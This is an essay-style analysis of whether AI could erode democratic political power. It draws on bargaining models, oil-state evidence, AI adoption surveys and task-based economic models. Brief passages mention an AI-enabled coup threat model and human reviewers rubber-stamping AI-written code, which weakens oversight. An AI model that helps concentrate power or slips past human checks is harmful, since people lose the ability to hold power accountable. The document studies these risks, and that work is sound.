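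### What the cases imply for AI

Classifying AI as a general-purpose technology therefore does little to predict its effect on political authority. *A New Industrial Revolution?* (Kishtainy, 2025), an article in the International Monetary Fund's magazine, compares AI with steam power, electricity and computing. Steam helped to change political rule by powering many of the factories whose workers demanded the vote and the trains that supplied mass armies, but another technology on the list mostly left political rule unchanged.

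Garfinkel (2023), in *The impact of artificial intelligence*, accepts that AI is a general-purpose technology and still expects it to change politics. He argues that such technologies typically transform economies, militaries and politics, but that many obstacles make the changes gradual and uneven across places. If AI eventually replaced human labour in most domains, he thinks the closest precedents would be the Neolithic Revolution, when people took up farming, and the Industrial Revolution. Narayanan and Kapoor could accept his account of general-purpose technologies, and Kulveit and colleagues could also accept his comparison with the two revolutions.

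Speed matters because people in the historical cases had time to respond. Workers spent decades forming unions and parties, and English taxpayers already had a parliament to bargain through. The R Street Institute, an American think tank, describes a scenario in which AI brings about, within a single lifetime, the kind of structural change that normally takes centuries. The decade that MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine would leave far less time to respond.

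It is harder to tell from the past which way AI would change political rule. Grain made it easier to take from people without their consent, while conscription and factory work made their cooperation more valuable. Precision weapons reduced the number of people a government needed. If AI replaces workers and officials as well as soldiers, its political effect might most resemble that of precision weapons, but extend to far more of what governments do. If people are still needed to direct and check the machines, as Narayanan expects, AI would be more like electricity.

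Garfinkel has predicted that democracy will probably recede within the next several centuries. One of his two reasons is that widespread democracy is recent. States have existed for about five thousand years, and until the last two hundred nearly all of them were dictatorships. Trends that have lasted only a couple of centuries often reverse. Several Greek cities governed themselves more or less democratically for about that long and then stopped, and witch-hunting spread through Europe after 1500 and had almost vanished by the early 1700s.

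His other reason builds on Acemoglu and Robinson. A landowner had a lot to fear from voters, who could divide his estate among themselves and go on farming it. A car manufacturer has less to fear, because a divided factory makes fewer cars and he can threaten to build his next factory abroad. The manufacturer also benefits from public schools and loses money when workers strike or riot. Widespread automation would reverse much of this. Strikes would cost him nothing, machines could put down protests, and citizens who lived on government payments might vote to take more of his wealth. Von Knebel similarly argues in *Tearing at the Seams?* that modern democracy depends on unusual conditions that may not last.

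The second reason is much stronger. Some trends do last, such as the spread of Christianity and Islam and the rise of the state. And if industrial conditions allowed democracy to spread, then thousands of years of dictatorship in farming societies are weak evidence about its prospects in industrial ones, unless automation brings the old conditions back. Garfinkel is also less certain than his prediction may sound. He once gave about a four in five chance that a substantially smaller share of people would live under democracy in a thousand years, but said nobody should treat the number as rigorous.

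### How far a few cases can support a forecast

Any of the four cases might refute the claim that technology never changes who rules, since one counterexample is enough. But they can't show how often technology does change who rules, because they are famous for their political effects. Estimating that would require a list of important technologies chosen without regard to politics, which would include refrigeration, plastics and the sewing machine. The essay *If AI is normal technology history is not reassuring* has the same selection problem. Its author admits starting with a conclusion, and tries to correct for that by asking ChatGPT to name the five largest technological transformations in history. But such a list will leave out technologies that changed little.

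The cases are also less independent than they look. Railways, conscription and factory work put pressure on the same European governments in the same decades, so historians can't easily tell which of them led to wider voting rights. Most of the evidence also comes from Europe. *Cliometric Approaches to War* describes a similar limitation in its own field, where most research concerns Europe, the United States and European colonies. A mechanism that worked among rival European kingdoms may not work under a single government with no close competitor.

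The choice of analogy can also settle a policy question before anyone has debated it. RAND, an American research organisation, observes that people already use analogies for AI to justify proposals for governing it. People who compare AI to nuclear weapons tend to propose inspections and strict limits on who may hold the technology, while those who compare it to electricity tend to propose safety standards. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) similarly argues that regulation can take hold gradually if AI develops like electricity or computing, but that existing laws could quickly become obsolete after a sharp break.

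These cases suggest what to look for, such as whether a government's revenue still comes from many people's wages and whether its security forces still need many willing recruits. They give little help with the most extreme forecast, in which rulers can get food, money and soldiers without most of the population, because no past rulers could do that. The first kings needed farmers to grow grain, and the generals who gave up mass armies still needed taxpayers to pay for missiles.

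## Whether people keep political power when their work is no longer needed

No past case directly shows what would happen to people's political power if their work were no longer needed. The structural view depends heavily on the answer, because if votes and courts can protect people who have no labour to withhold, AI could take over most jobs and leave political authority much as it is.

### A simple bargaining model

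Acemoglu and Robinson argued that the rich extended the vote to avoid revolution. A much simpler model in the same spirit shows what AI could change. Suppose a small group runs a country, and workers threaten to strike unless they get a larger share of what the country produces. The group can give them something, sit out the strike or end it by force. It will choose whatever costs it least, so it will never give up more than the smaller of the other two costs:

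largest concession = the smaller of (cost of the strike, cost of repression)

The numbers below are invented for illustration, and output is 100 throughout.

| Situation | Cost of the strike | Cost of repression | Largest concession |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 60 | 40 | 40 |
| AI does the workers' jobs | 10 | 40 | 10 |
| AI does the policing | 60 | 10 | 10 |

In this model, either change is enough by itself to take away workers' leverage. Being indispensable doesn't help workers if the police can easily force them back to work. If the ruling group hardly notices a strike, it doesn't help the strikers that soldiers would refuse to shoot them.

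Under this model, the effect could also come late. If automation reduces the cost of a strike from 60 to 45, the largest concession is still 40, because repression costs 40 and is still cheaper than a strike. Workers start to lose only when a strike would cost less than 40. Steady wages and benefits in the early years of automation would therefore be weak evidence that people will keep their influence.

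The two costs are also connected. Repression is expensive partly because people in prison don't produce anything, so replacing workers makes it cheaper to lock them up.

### What the model leaves out

The argument that people lose political power when their work is no longer needed leaves out other sources of power, most importantly elections. Voters can remove a government without harming the economy, and a party that wants their votes has to offer them something even if none of them works. Courts can order a ministry to pay a benefit it would rather cut. People who own houses or shares have wealth they didn't need to strike to get. Ruling groups also quarrel, and the losing faction may look for allies among the public. Some officials believe in the rights they administer, and would refuse to stop a widow's pension no matter how much money that saved.

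The model can include some of these as further losses from repression. Suppose a government that uses machines to repress strikers still loses 25 through resignations, lawsuits and lost trade. Its total loss from repression is then 35 instead of 10, and the strikers keep most of their bargaining power.

But this works only while the strike itself is expensive. If AI does the strikers' jobs, the government doesn't need to repress anyone. It can let them march and picket for as long as they like, at a cost of 10, so a constitutional right to strike won't help them. They need some way to decide what the government does, as well as the freedom to object to it, and voting is the main way they have.

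### States that live on oil

Governments that depend on oil revenue are the closest thing to a real test. In *The Intelligence Curse*, Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine (2025) argue that AGI would be more like oil than like the steam engine. AGI takes immense capital to develop, a few companies and states would probably control it, and it could bring in revenue without most people's work. Like Kulveit and colleagues, they expect governments that depend on AI revenue to lose their financial reason to look after people, so the only remaining pressure to do so would be people's power to vote or revolt. Parents might still want human teachers, for example, but the state would have less reason to pay for schools.

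Drago and Laine expect this "intelligence curse" to be stronger than the oil curse. Oil runs out, which gives governments some reason to develop other industries, and an oil state still needs human officials and soldiers.

However, oil states differ greatly in how they treat their people. Drago and Laine quote the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who compare Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Both countries had resource revenues of just over $8,000 per person between 1995 and 2014, and in each, one autocrat had ruled since the 1970s. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109.

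Eibl and Hertog explain generous welfare in states like Oman by credible threats of revolt, which gave rulers a reason to spend money on the public. That fits the bargaining model, but *The Intelligence Curse* treats the threat of revolt as poor protection against AI, since a ruler can stop paying once the threat has passed and AI surveillance might prevent one from arising. Oman also shows that people can live much better without gaining any power to choose their ruler. The same could be true of a society in which AI made everyone comfortable.

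### Whether oil prevents democracy

Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, used data from 113 countries between 1971 and 1997, controlling for income, religion, OECD membership, and how democratic each country had been five years earlier. In his main model, a country whose fuel exports were worth 45% of GDP, about Nigeria's level, would score roughly 1.5 points lower on a ten-point democracy scale than a similar country with no fuel exports.

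Ross found at least limited support for three explanations. Governments with oil money can keep taxes low and buy support, so people make fewer demands. They can also pay for larger security forces. And growth based on oil may not produce the educated, specialised workforce that found it easier to organise in other places. The tax argument is the most relevant to AI, but it has critics. Ross quotes the Middle East specialist John Waterbury, who saw little evidence that taxation in the region had ever made people demand an account of how the money was spent. Heavy taxes had led to revolts, but not to pressure for democracy.

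A larger problem is that oil states differ from other countries in many ways besides oil. Saudi Arabia might have been a monarchy without it. Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, tried to solve this by following each country over time, using records going back as far as 1800. If oil harms democracy, a country should become less democratic, or democratise more slowly, as its oil income grows. They found no systematic tendency of this kind. Ross himself had already reported in a footnote that oil was no longer statistically significant when he used a method that removes fixed differences between countries.

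Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed Haber and Menaldo's data and concluded that each side was partly right. Most of those two centuries provided little evidence about oil, because no country produced an economically significant amount before 1918 and only four did in 1949. Even then, a few foreign companies kept most of the profits from oil produced outside the West. Governments took over those profits during the 1970s by nationalising the industry or forcing the companies to accept worse terms.

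Andersen and Ross found no strong evidence that oil held back democracy up to the 1970s. After 1980, countries without significant oil became democratic at more than twice the rate of those with it. When Andersen and Ross counted only larger producers as oil states, the difference was fivefold. The post-1980 effect also appeared when they compared each country with itself over time.

This answers Haber and Menaldo well but leaves some doubt about the cause. Oil prices rose sharply in the same decade that governments took control, so it is hard to separate the effect of who received the profits from the effect of their growth.

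The pattern also isn't universal. According to *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?*, the political scientist Thad Dunning found that Latin American countries rich in oil were on average more democratic than their neighbours, and that the region's dictatorships were more likely to democratise if they had oil. This may be because a government with oil money has less need to tax the rich, so they have less to fear from voters. AI could have a similar effect if it made a country so productive that supporting everyone cost the owners very little.

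### What oil can show about AI

If Ross's original comparison is right, governments that depend on AI revenue will tend to be less accountable, though there will be exceptions. If Haber and Menaldo are right that the apparent effect of oil came from other features of the countries that had it, Drago and Laine lose much of their best evidence.

If Andersen and Ross are right, the danger to democracy depends a lot on whether AI profits go to the government. These profits now go mostly to private companies, as oil profits did before the 1970s. The danger might therefore grow if a government nationalised its AI companies or came to rely mainly on taxing them for revenue. Public control may then be less safe than people commonly assume.

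Most of these studies also examine whether dictatorships become democratic. In *The Politics of the Resource Curse*, Ross (2013) concluded that there was robust evidence that oil makes authoritarian governments last longer. That is a serious warning about AI in China or the Gulf, but it is weaker evidence on whether AI would end democracy in a country that already has it.

The evidence about existing democracies is more encouraging. *The Intelligence Curse* cites Masi and Ricciuti (2019), who found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already relatively democratic did not. Norway, the best-known example, had been a stable democracy since independence in 1905, with little corruption and an active press, when it discovered oil. It put its oil money into a national fund now worth more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 per person.

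Norway is probably the strongest evidence that good institutions can survive a change in how they are funded. But Norwegians kept working, and oil supplies only about 30% of the state's revenue. Norway therefore shows that a democracy can handle a large income that doesn't come from taxing its citizens, but not what would happen if it didn't need their work at all.

### Carvalho's worst case

The economist Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, describes how such a democracy might fail. He calls his scenario a "tail risk", an unlikely but terrible outcome. As in the bargaining model, the elite stops needing workers and also becomes better at suppressing dissent.

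Carvalho thinks the result could be worse than feudalism. A medieval lord was far more powerful than his peasants, but he needed them to grow his food, and needed a steward, a clerk and a blacksmith to run his estate. He also had traditional obligations to these people. Carvalho asks readers to imagine a family that owns a car factory. Today the family sells cars, pays taxes on the profits and spends the rest on goods and services from other people. With advanced robotics, the family could convert the factory to make robots that grow its food and clean its house. It would then have little to do with anyone else, and the government would find it hard to tax because it bought and sold nothing.

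He is sceptical of people who expect a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, to solve the problem. They assume democracy will survive the concentration of wealth. If it doesn't, he argues, the elite will have no reason to pay.

His evidence is strongest on repression. He cites research by Beraja and colleagues, who found that local governments in China responded to unrest by buying facial-recognition systems, and that these purchases reduced unrest. This suggests that AI is already making repression easier in at least one country, well before AGI. He also points out that AI companies could gain the leverage that workers lose. If a country's businesses ran on a few companies' systems, those companies could threaten to switch the systems off, which would be equivalent to a national strike.

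The weakest part of the argument is the claim that elites would have no incentive to support the public. A party that needs votes has that incentive, so the claim holds only if elections have already stopped mattering, and whether that would happen is the question in dispute. Carvalho also usually treats the elite as a single group. But his self-sufficient families might need a state to protect them from one another, and he concedes that citizens may have to rely on rivalry within the elite. He describes a way things could go badly wrong and acknowledges how speculative it is.

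### Votes without work

Retired people are an obvious objection to the idea that political power depends on labour. They can't strike, yet politicians work hard to please them because there are a lot of them and they vote. Britain's "triple lock", for example, normally raises the state pension each year by whichever is highest of inflation, wage growth and 2.5%. Unemployed people, full-time carers and many disabled people also have rights that don't depend on a job.

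A defender of the structural view can reply that all these people live in societies that need most of their citizens. Workers expect to grow old, and most have parents, so a government that abolished pensions would face opposition from workers as well as pensioners. Police officers would have to arrest protesters who looked like their grandparents. Pensioners may therefore owe some of their security to people who still work, and pensions might become easier to take away if hardly anyone did.

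But it doesn't show that votes have no force of their own. If a bill to cut pensions fails because forty legislators fear losing their seats, voting has protected those pensions, whatever the history behind it. For the structural view to hold, somebody would also have to override the election or make it meaningless. People would then depend on judges and officers to enforce the result, or on AI systems designed to obey the law.

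In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine describe a slower process, driven by competition between countries. They cite MacInnes and colleagues, who argue that countries can keep only the institutions that let them compete with their rivals. Because bronze was scarce, a small elite with chariots and bronze weapons could dominate Bronze Age battlefields. Iron made it possible to arm many more people, and power spread more widely. Drago and Laine think modern democracy has benefited in a similar way, because countries with educated and free citizens have tended to be richer and stronger. If AI ended that advantage, a country that spent heavily on its people might fall behind one that spent the money on data centres.

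They admit that culture and institutions have a lot of inertia. A pressure that takes two centuries to wear down a democracy leaves people time to respond. They also assume that looking after people would be a serious burden in a very rich economy. But if output grew tenfold, a country could keep its citizens in comfort with a much smaller share of output than it spends now.

Votes therefore seem to give people without jobs real power, but nobody has tested this in a society where almost everyone lacks a job.

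### Replacing wages with ownership

If people lose the bargaining power that comes from work, owning part of the AI might replace some of it. Stiefenhofer (2025), in *Techno-Feudalism and the Rise of AGI*, proposes "universal AI dividends", along with progressive taxes and possibly public ownership of AI industries. To support this, he measures how far economic power has shifted by the share of total income that goes to AGI labour and AGI-owned capital. This share is a poor guide to political power because it would count AI earnings as a shift away from citizens even if citizens owned all the AI. In the simplest version of his model, the share depends only on parameters that the modeller chooses, so it can't show that such a shift will happen.

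The main attraction of ownership is that people would receive income without having to bargain for it each year. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that output is 100, 70 of it goes to the owners of AI, and the public owns 40% of the AI. The public would receive 28, compared with the 10 it could get by bargaining once its labour was no longer worth much. But if the ruling group could seize those shares at a cost of 10, it would gain by doing so, so the public's shares would be only as safe as the courts and elections that protect them.

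Who holds the shares also matters. A government that held them directly would receive the money whether or not its citizens worked, much as oil states have since the 1970s. Andersen and Ross note that many rulers used national oil companies to gain more control over patronage. A fund that ministers couldn't take money from would be safer, though whoever appointed its managers might still have some control over it. Giving each citizen a personal share would disperse control further. The government would probably have to ban people from selling their shares, or the poorest might soon have none.

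A dividend alone also doesn't give people influence over an AI company. A million recipients would need shares that carry votes and someone to organise them to vote together. With enough votes, public shareholders could block a merger or dismiss a chief executive. That power wouldn't depend on their work, although it would still depend on the company obeying the law.

The more familiar alternative is to tax the owners and leave the shares in private hands. *Would democracy survive an AGI-supercharged economy?*, by Dorrell, describes an International Monetary Fund study of British households, which estimated that a 15% tax on capital income would reduce total income by more than twice as much as it raised. Owners can also move their capital abroad. And a government that financed everyone's income by taxing a few technology companies might start listening mainly to those companies.

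Other proposals would strengthen the vote or preserve the value of work. Carvalho suggests choosing some legislators by lot, as ancient Athens chose many of its officials, so that ordinary people would hold seats that money couldn't buy. He also wants competition authorities to consider not only prices but also how much of the economy one person or company controls. Drago and Laine would rather develop AI that keeps people useful. If that worked, it would address the cause of the problem, but it would fail if fully automated firms turned out to be cheaper.

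The bargaining model supports acting early, whichever remedy people choose. In the example, workers can demand up to 40 before AI replaces them and only 10 afterwards. They would do better to use their current bargaining power to obtain lasting rights, such as voting shares or constitutional protections, than to accept higher wages for a few years. Carvalho also argues that reform will be easiest before anyone knows who will win and lose.

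### What would count as evidence

In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine say that one sign the curse had begun would be a shift in the sources of government revenue towards those of an oil state. In 2022, company taxes made up 11.5% of revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Dorrell reports that taxes on employment supplied just over 67% of American government revenue in 2024 and 46% of British revenue.

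Such a shift, though, would show only that governments had become less dependent on workers. People who trust democratic institutions could expect that too, so the disagreement is about what governments would do next.

The structural view would gain support if established democracies began to cut schools and benefits as their revenue came to depend on AI, even though voters objected and the money was available. It would gain more if governments used automated policing to help them stay in power after losing elections, or if cuts fell first on people who neither worked nor had close ties to workers.

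Strikes could provide earlier evidence. Dorrell notes that Hollywood writers won limits on the use of AI in 2023, after a strike of nearly five months, and that American dockworkers later won protection against fully automated equipment. If unions in heavily automated industries kept losing such protections while unions elsewhere kept theirs, that would suggest that bargaining power depends on the need for labour, but it would not show that voters were losing power too.

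The view that people would keep political power would gain support if a democracy came to rely on AI for most of its revenue and its voters could still raise taxes on AI companies, extend benefits and remove governments that refused. The most convincing case would be a country where few people worked and the government still handed over power after losing an election, even though its machines could have kept it in office.

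## How fast AI is spreading through firms and governments

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's largest effects to take decades, because organisations have to change how they work before they gain much from it. In one of their examples, electric motors did little for factory productivity for about thirty years. If they are right, people will have time to protect their influence through ordinary politics.

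### Rebuilding the factory

*From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes steam-powered factories in which one large engine turned metal shafts that hung from the ceiling along the length of each floor. Leather belts carried the power down to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. The whole network turned all day, even when few machines were in use, and one broken shaft could stop a roomful of machines.

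The first factories to use electric power mostly replaced the engine and kept everything else. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, in the 1890s, one motor in the basement drove 1,200 looms. The owners could now bring in power from a dam upriver, but the shafts and belts inside the mill stayed as they were.

Manufacturers later gave each group of machines a motor and a short shaft, and eventually gave each machine its own motor. This last arrangement, called unit drive, let them place machines in whatever order suited the work. They could also build lighter, single-storey factories that didn't have to support heavy shafts, and alter one section without shutting down the rest.

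The economic historian Paul David used this history to explain why computers had done so little for measured productivity. Edison introduced central power stations in 1881, but electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the power that drove American factory machinery in 1899, and took roughly two more decades to reach half, according to *The Dynamo and the Computer* (David, 1990). *Understanding Digital Technology’s Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* (David, 2000) linked the eventual surge in productivity to unit drive. Manufacturing output had grown by less than 1% a year relative to the labour and capital that went into it for about thirty years, then grew by more than 5% a year between 1919 and 1929, according to *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999).

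The delay was partly financial. Factory owners had little reason to scrap steam-powered plants that still worked, and electricity became much cheaper only after about 1914, as utilities built large stations and regional networks. Labour also became more expensive after mass immigration from Europe ended, with hourly industrial wages 50 to 70% higher, relative to prices, than a decade earlier. David and Wright think the surge came from the new factories and the new labour market together.

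Electrification therefore doesn't show that every such technology needs forty years. David warned against using it to predict the path of computers, which he thought would depend on private and political decisions not yet made. The more modest lesson is that the biggest gains come after people have rebuilt their organisations around the technology, which takes more than buying the machines.

### The productivity J-curve

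Official statistics can also hide the early benefits. Suppose a firm of 100 people takes ten of them off their normal jobs for a year to redesign its work around AI. Output falls from 100 units to 90, so measured productivity falls by 10%. But the ten have been building a better way to run the firm, and national accounts measure that kind of investment poorly. If output later rises to 120 units, the statistics will exaggerate the improvement because they left out the work that made it possible.

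Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021), in *The Productivity J-Curve*, named this pattern after the shape of the graph, which dips before it climbs. They estimated that American productivity at the end of 2017 would be 15.9% above the official figure if the hidden investment in computer hardware and software were counted. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues looked at AI in 2018, they found its effects on the statistics were small but growing.

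*The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025) studied American manufacturers in 2017 and 2021, before ChatGPT was released, and found that AI at first made them less productive. Half-finished goods piled up while firms adjusted. Early adopters that got through this period later grew faster on average.

Because of the J-curve, a technology that will eventually raise productivity can look the same for years as one that never will. Weak productivity figures today are therefore compatible with almost any view of AI.

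### How many people use AI, and how much

Surveys of AI use have produced widely different results. Allen (2026) compared three of them for the Federal Reserve in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) reported more detailed results from the Census Bureau's survey of firms.

| What the survey counted | Period | Share | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
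| American firms using AI in any business function | November 2025 to January 2026 | 18% | *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* |
| The same, weighted by number of employees | November 2025 to January 2026 | 32% | *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* |
| Workforce at firms using AI, according to senior executives | November 2025 | 78% | Allen |
| Workers using generative AI at work at all | November 2025 | 41% | Allen |
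| Workers using it daily | November 2025 | 12% | Allen |

Allen attributes much of the gap between 18% and 78% to firm size, since most firms are tiny and large ones use AI more. But weighting the Census figure by employment raises it only to 32%, so firm size can't explain the whole gap. He also suggests that Census respondents may report only substantial uses, and that executives may feel pressure to say their firms use AI.

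Until November 2025, the Census Bureau asked whether a firm used AI "in producing goods or services". By that measure, the share of firms using AI had risen by 3.9 percentage points in a year, to just under 10% in September. The bureau then began asking about use in "any of its business functions", and the share for December was about 18%. Much of that near-doubling in three months came from the new wording, so the two series are not directly comparable.

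As measured by the new question, AI use has grown steadily but not dramatically. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reported use of between 17% and 20% from December to early May. The trade publication TechInformed, describing a government working paper, reported just over 21% for the second quarter.

Most of this use is shallow. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that 57% of firms that had adopted AI used it in three or fewer business functions, most often sales and marketing. In the survey of executives that Allen cites, 35% of respondents used AI for up to an hour a week and 29% for between one and five hours. Narayanan's slides for the World Bank give an older estimate that 40% of American adults used generative AI, but that it assisted with only 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours.

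The Census survey covers only businesses, so it can't show how far AI has spread through government, which matters more for political authority. Individual cases suggest that governments can adopt AI quickly when they want to. DOGE applied language models to many tasks within months of its creation, and local governments in China bought facial-recognition systems in response to unrest, though neither case shows how common such uses are.

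### From more code to more software

AI should show results first in programming, because programmers adopted it early and their work leaves detailed records. The records matter because people misjudge how much AI helps them. Quartz (2026) describes a trial by METR in which developers using AI believed they had finished 20% faster but had taken 19% longer. METR later found some signs of a speed-up with newer tools but considered them unreliable.

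In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within a year, measured by merged pull requests (proposed changes accepted into the company's code) per engineer. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The company reached its target only in the tenth month. Developers' output rose by about 12% when they started using AI and kept rising with practice.

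The gain was concentrated in projects begun since 2022 and barely appeared in older ones, much as electric motors achieved little in factories designed for steam. It also strained code reviewers, who each had to handle about twice as many changes. Automated review soon covered more changes than human review did, and people increasingly approved changes without comment. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, so quality may not have suffered. Still, approval without comment looks much like the unthinking approval that Narayanan and Kapoor feared if a person had to sign off on everything an AI system did.

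He and his colleagues caution that merged changes are only a proxy for productivity. They also think the results are closer to an upper bound than to an industry average, because the company was enthusiastic about AI and didn't limit its use.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. Adopting successive generations of AI tools raised the number of changes they saved by 180%, projects they worked on by 50% and finished releases by only 30%. More new apps appeared in several of the four online marketplaces the researchers examined, but total use of new apps in their first three months, measured by ratings or downloads, did not rise in any of the four.

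The researchers attribute the shrinking gains to the human work that remains between writing code and releasing it. Their estimates fit an "elasticity of substitution" of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, which means that more of one does little to make up for a shortage of the other. If, for illustration, the two count equally and both start at 1, this elasticity implies:

output = (½ × AI output⁻³ + ½ × human effort⁻³)^(−1/3)

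Doubling AI's output then raises the total by about 21%. Increasing it without limit raises the total by only 26%, as long as human effort stays the same.

This is good evidence for the normal technology view, but the ceiling exists only while people review, test and release the software. The company that He and colleagues studied had already handed much of its reviewing to AI. Quartz points out that part of the gap may also be a delay, because code written today may not ship for months. Demirer and colleagues also could not measure software that companies make for their own use.

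### When might half of firms use AI?

If the share of American firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, which is close to the pace since the end of 2025, it would be growing by half a percentage point a month. At that pace, it would take another 56 months to reach 50%, in about the spring of 2031.

Adoption is rarely that regular. It tends to speed up as products improve and firms copy one another, then slow down when only reluctant firms are left. On a standard S-shaped curve through the same two figures, the wait would be about 40 months. If the share kept growing by the same percentage every eight months, the wait would be about 33 months.

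Factory electrification shows that a straight-line projection can be far too low. Horsepower figures compiled by Atack and Bateman in *Power in manufacturing* imply that electric motors went from about 5% of factory power in 1899 to 12% in 1904. At that rate they would have reached half in about 1932, but they had reached 55% by 1919. A straight line can also be too optimistic. Allen notes that growth in AI use, as measured by the old Census question, slowed in the spring of 2025. Some of the roughly 57% of American firms with fewer than five employees may never find much use for AI.

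The two halfway marks also measure different things. When motors reached 50%, they supplied half of the power driving factory machinery. The AI mark is a share of firms, and a firm counts as a user if its marketing department drafts advertisements with a chatbot. In the older estimate, the share of working hours that involved AI was smaller than electric motors' share of factory power in 1899.

### Does AI have to wait?

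People who expect AGI to change political authority have some good reasons to think AI will spread faster than electricity did. Firms can use AI over the networks and computers they already have and switch to a better model without rebuilding anything, whereas factory owners in 1905 had to install new wiring and could only get a better motor by replacing the old one. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the share of code changes labelled as AI-written went from almost none to about 90% in little more than two years, rising fastest after the release of one new model.

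Unlike a motor, AI might also do some of the reorganising itself, such as rewriting old software or working out how an office should divide its tasks. The company's older projects are some evidence against this, since they had the most to gain from rewriting and benefited least. That result may only reflect the limits of the tools available in early 2026.

The most serious objection is that politics and security don't depend on average adoption. The coup plotter Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe needs the army to use AI, but not the wider economy. If only one organisation in a thousand relied on AI, and those few included the interior ministry and the police, nobody could see the danger from the national adoption rate.

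Narayanan and Kapoor argue that no capability threshold will bring sudden impacts. They expect consequential uses to spread only as reliability, law and trust allow, even where the software is easy to get. Those limits are weakest for governments that don't have to answer for their mistakes. So the claim that AI's impact depends on its diffusion is well supported in the economy so far, but these figures hardly test it for the state.

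### What pace would count against each side

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to take decades to spread. How deeply firms use AI is a better test of this than how many have tried it. Electric motors took about twenty years to go from 5% to 55% of factory power. If AI did half of office work within five years, and finished output rose along with it, their expectation would be wrong. It would also be doubtful if courts and benefit agencies soon let AI make final decisions that nobody checked.

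MacAskill and Moorhouse's forecast of a century's progress in a decade would look weak if, by the early 2030s, AI agents could do most office tasks in tests but still handled only a few per cent of working hours. The same result would weaken Kulveit and colleagues' argument less, because people could lose their influence slowly as well as quickly. Slow adoption by shops and law firms would not be evidence against the danger of a coup. The relevant measure of that danger is how quickly armies, police forces and ministries use AI to replace people who could refuse an order.

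## Whether AI replaces human work or leaves people essential

AI could spread to every office and still leave most people in work, as long as their jobs included something that only a person could do. Economists study this possibility by treating production as a list of tasks. In a restaurant, for example, the tasks include ordering the food, cooking it, serving it and doing the accounts. If a machine can do one of these tasks, the owner uses the machine or a person, whichever is cheaper. Otherwise the owner has to hire someone.

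### The last human task

Suppose an economy has 100 workers and ten tasks, and each unit of output takes one unit of every task. A worker can do one unit of any task in a day, so with ten workers on each task the economy produces ten units a day. Machines then take over nine of the tasks at no cost, and everyone moves to the tenth. Output rises to 100 units a day, ten times what it was. It can't rise any further, however good the machines become, because 100 people can do only 100 units of the tenth task. If machines do a share *s* of the tasks:

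largest output = original output ÷ (1 − *s*)

Wages rise tenfold as well. Nobody can charge for machines that are free and unlimited, so the people doing the tenth task earn all the income.

That protection ends when machines do every task. If machines do 99% of the tasks, workers earn 100 times their original wage, but once machines do the last 1%, nobody needs to hire a worker. Output then depends on whatever else is scarce, such as chips or electricity, and the income goes to the people who own it.

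Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied this reasoning to AI and growth in a 2019 paper. They linked it to Baumol's cost disease, in which a growing share of spending goes to the things that are still expensive as machines make other things cheap. Farms, for example, produce far more food than they did a century ago but make up a much smaller share of the economy. An economy could therefore automate some of its remaining tasks every year, indefinitely, without growth exploding or workers losing most of the income. The essential tasks that are hardest to improve would limit how fast the economy grows.

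### If customers can do without it

The tenfold limit assumes fixed proportions, which means an elasticity of substitution of zero. In practice people can often make do with more of one thing and less of another, so the elasticity is higher. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, derive the highest wage that workers could reach if machines were unlimited. As a multiple of the wage before any automation, and with an elasticity σ below 1, it is:

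highest wage = (1 − *s*)^(−1/(1 − σ))

| Share of tasks automated | σ = 0 | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 2.5 times | 4 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 22 times | 100 times |
| 99% | 100 times | 464 times | 10,000 times |

Easier substitution raises the limit because cheap machine work can partly make up for scarce human work. As the elasticity of substitution approaches 1, the limit disappears. When it equals 1, people who do a tenth of the tasks earn a tenth of the income.

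Above 1, people's share of income shrinks towards zero as machines multiply, even if some tasks remain that no machine can do. A concert pianist may be impossible to replace, but that won't protect her income if most listeners are just as happy with recordings. To protect people's share of income, the tasks that AI can't do must also be ones that the rest of the economy can't easily manage without.

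### Acemoglu's small estimate

In 2024 Daron Acemoglu used a task model to estimate how much AI would raise American productivity over ten years. His method, which Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, bases on a result called Hulten's theorem, multiplies the share of tasks that AI affects by the average saving on each. Writing in Fortune (2024), he put the share at about 4.6% and the saving at about 14%:

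0.046 × 0.14 ≈ 0.0064

His published figure is 0.66%, or about 0.06% a year. He thought even that might be too high, because some of the tasks have no clear measure of success for AI to learn from. *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, replied that a gain of about 0.7 percentage points a year was plausible, roughly ten times as much.

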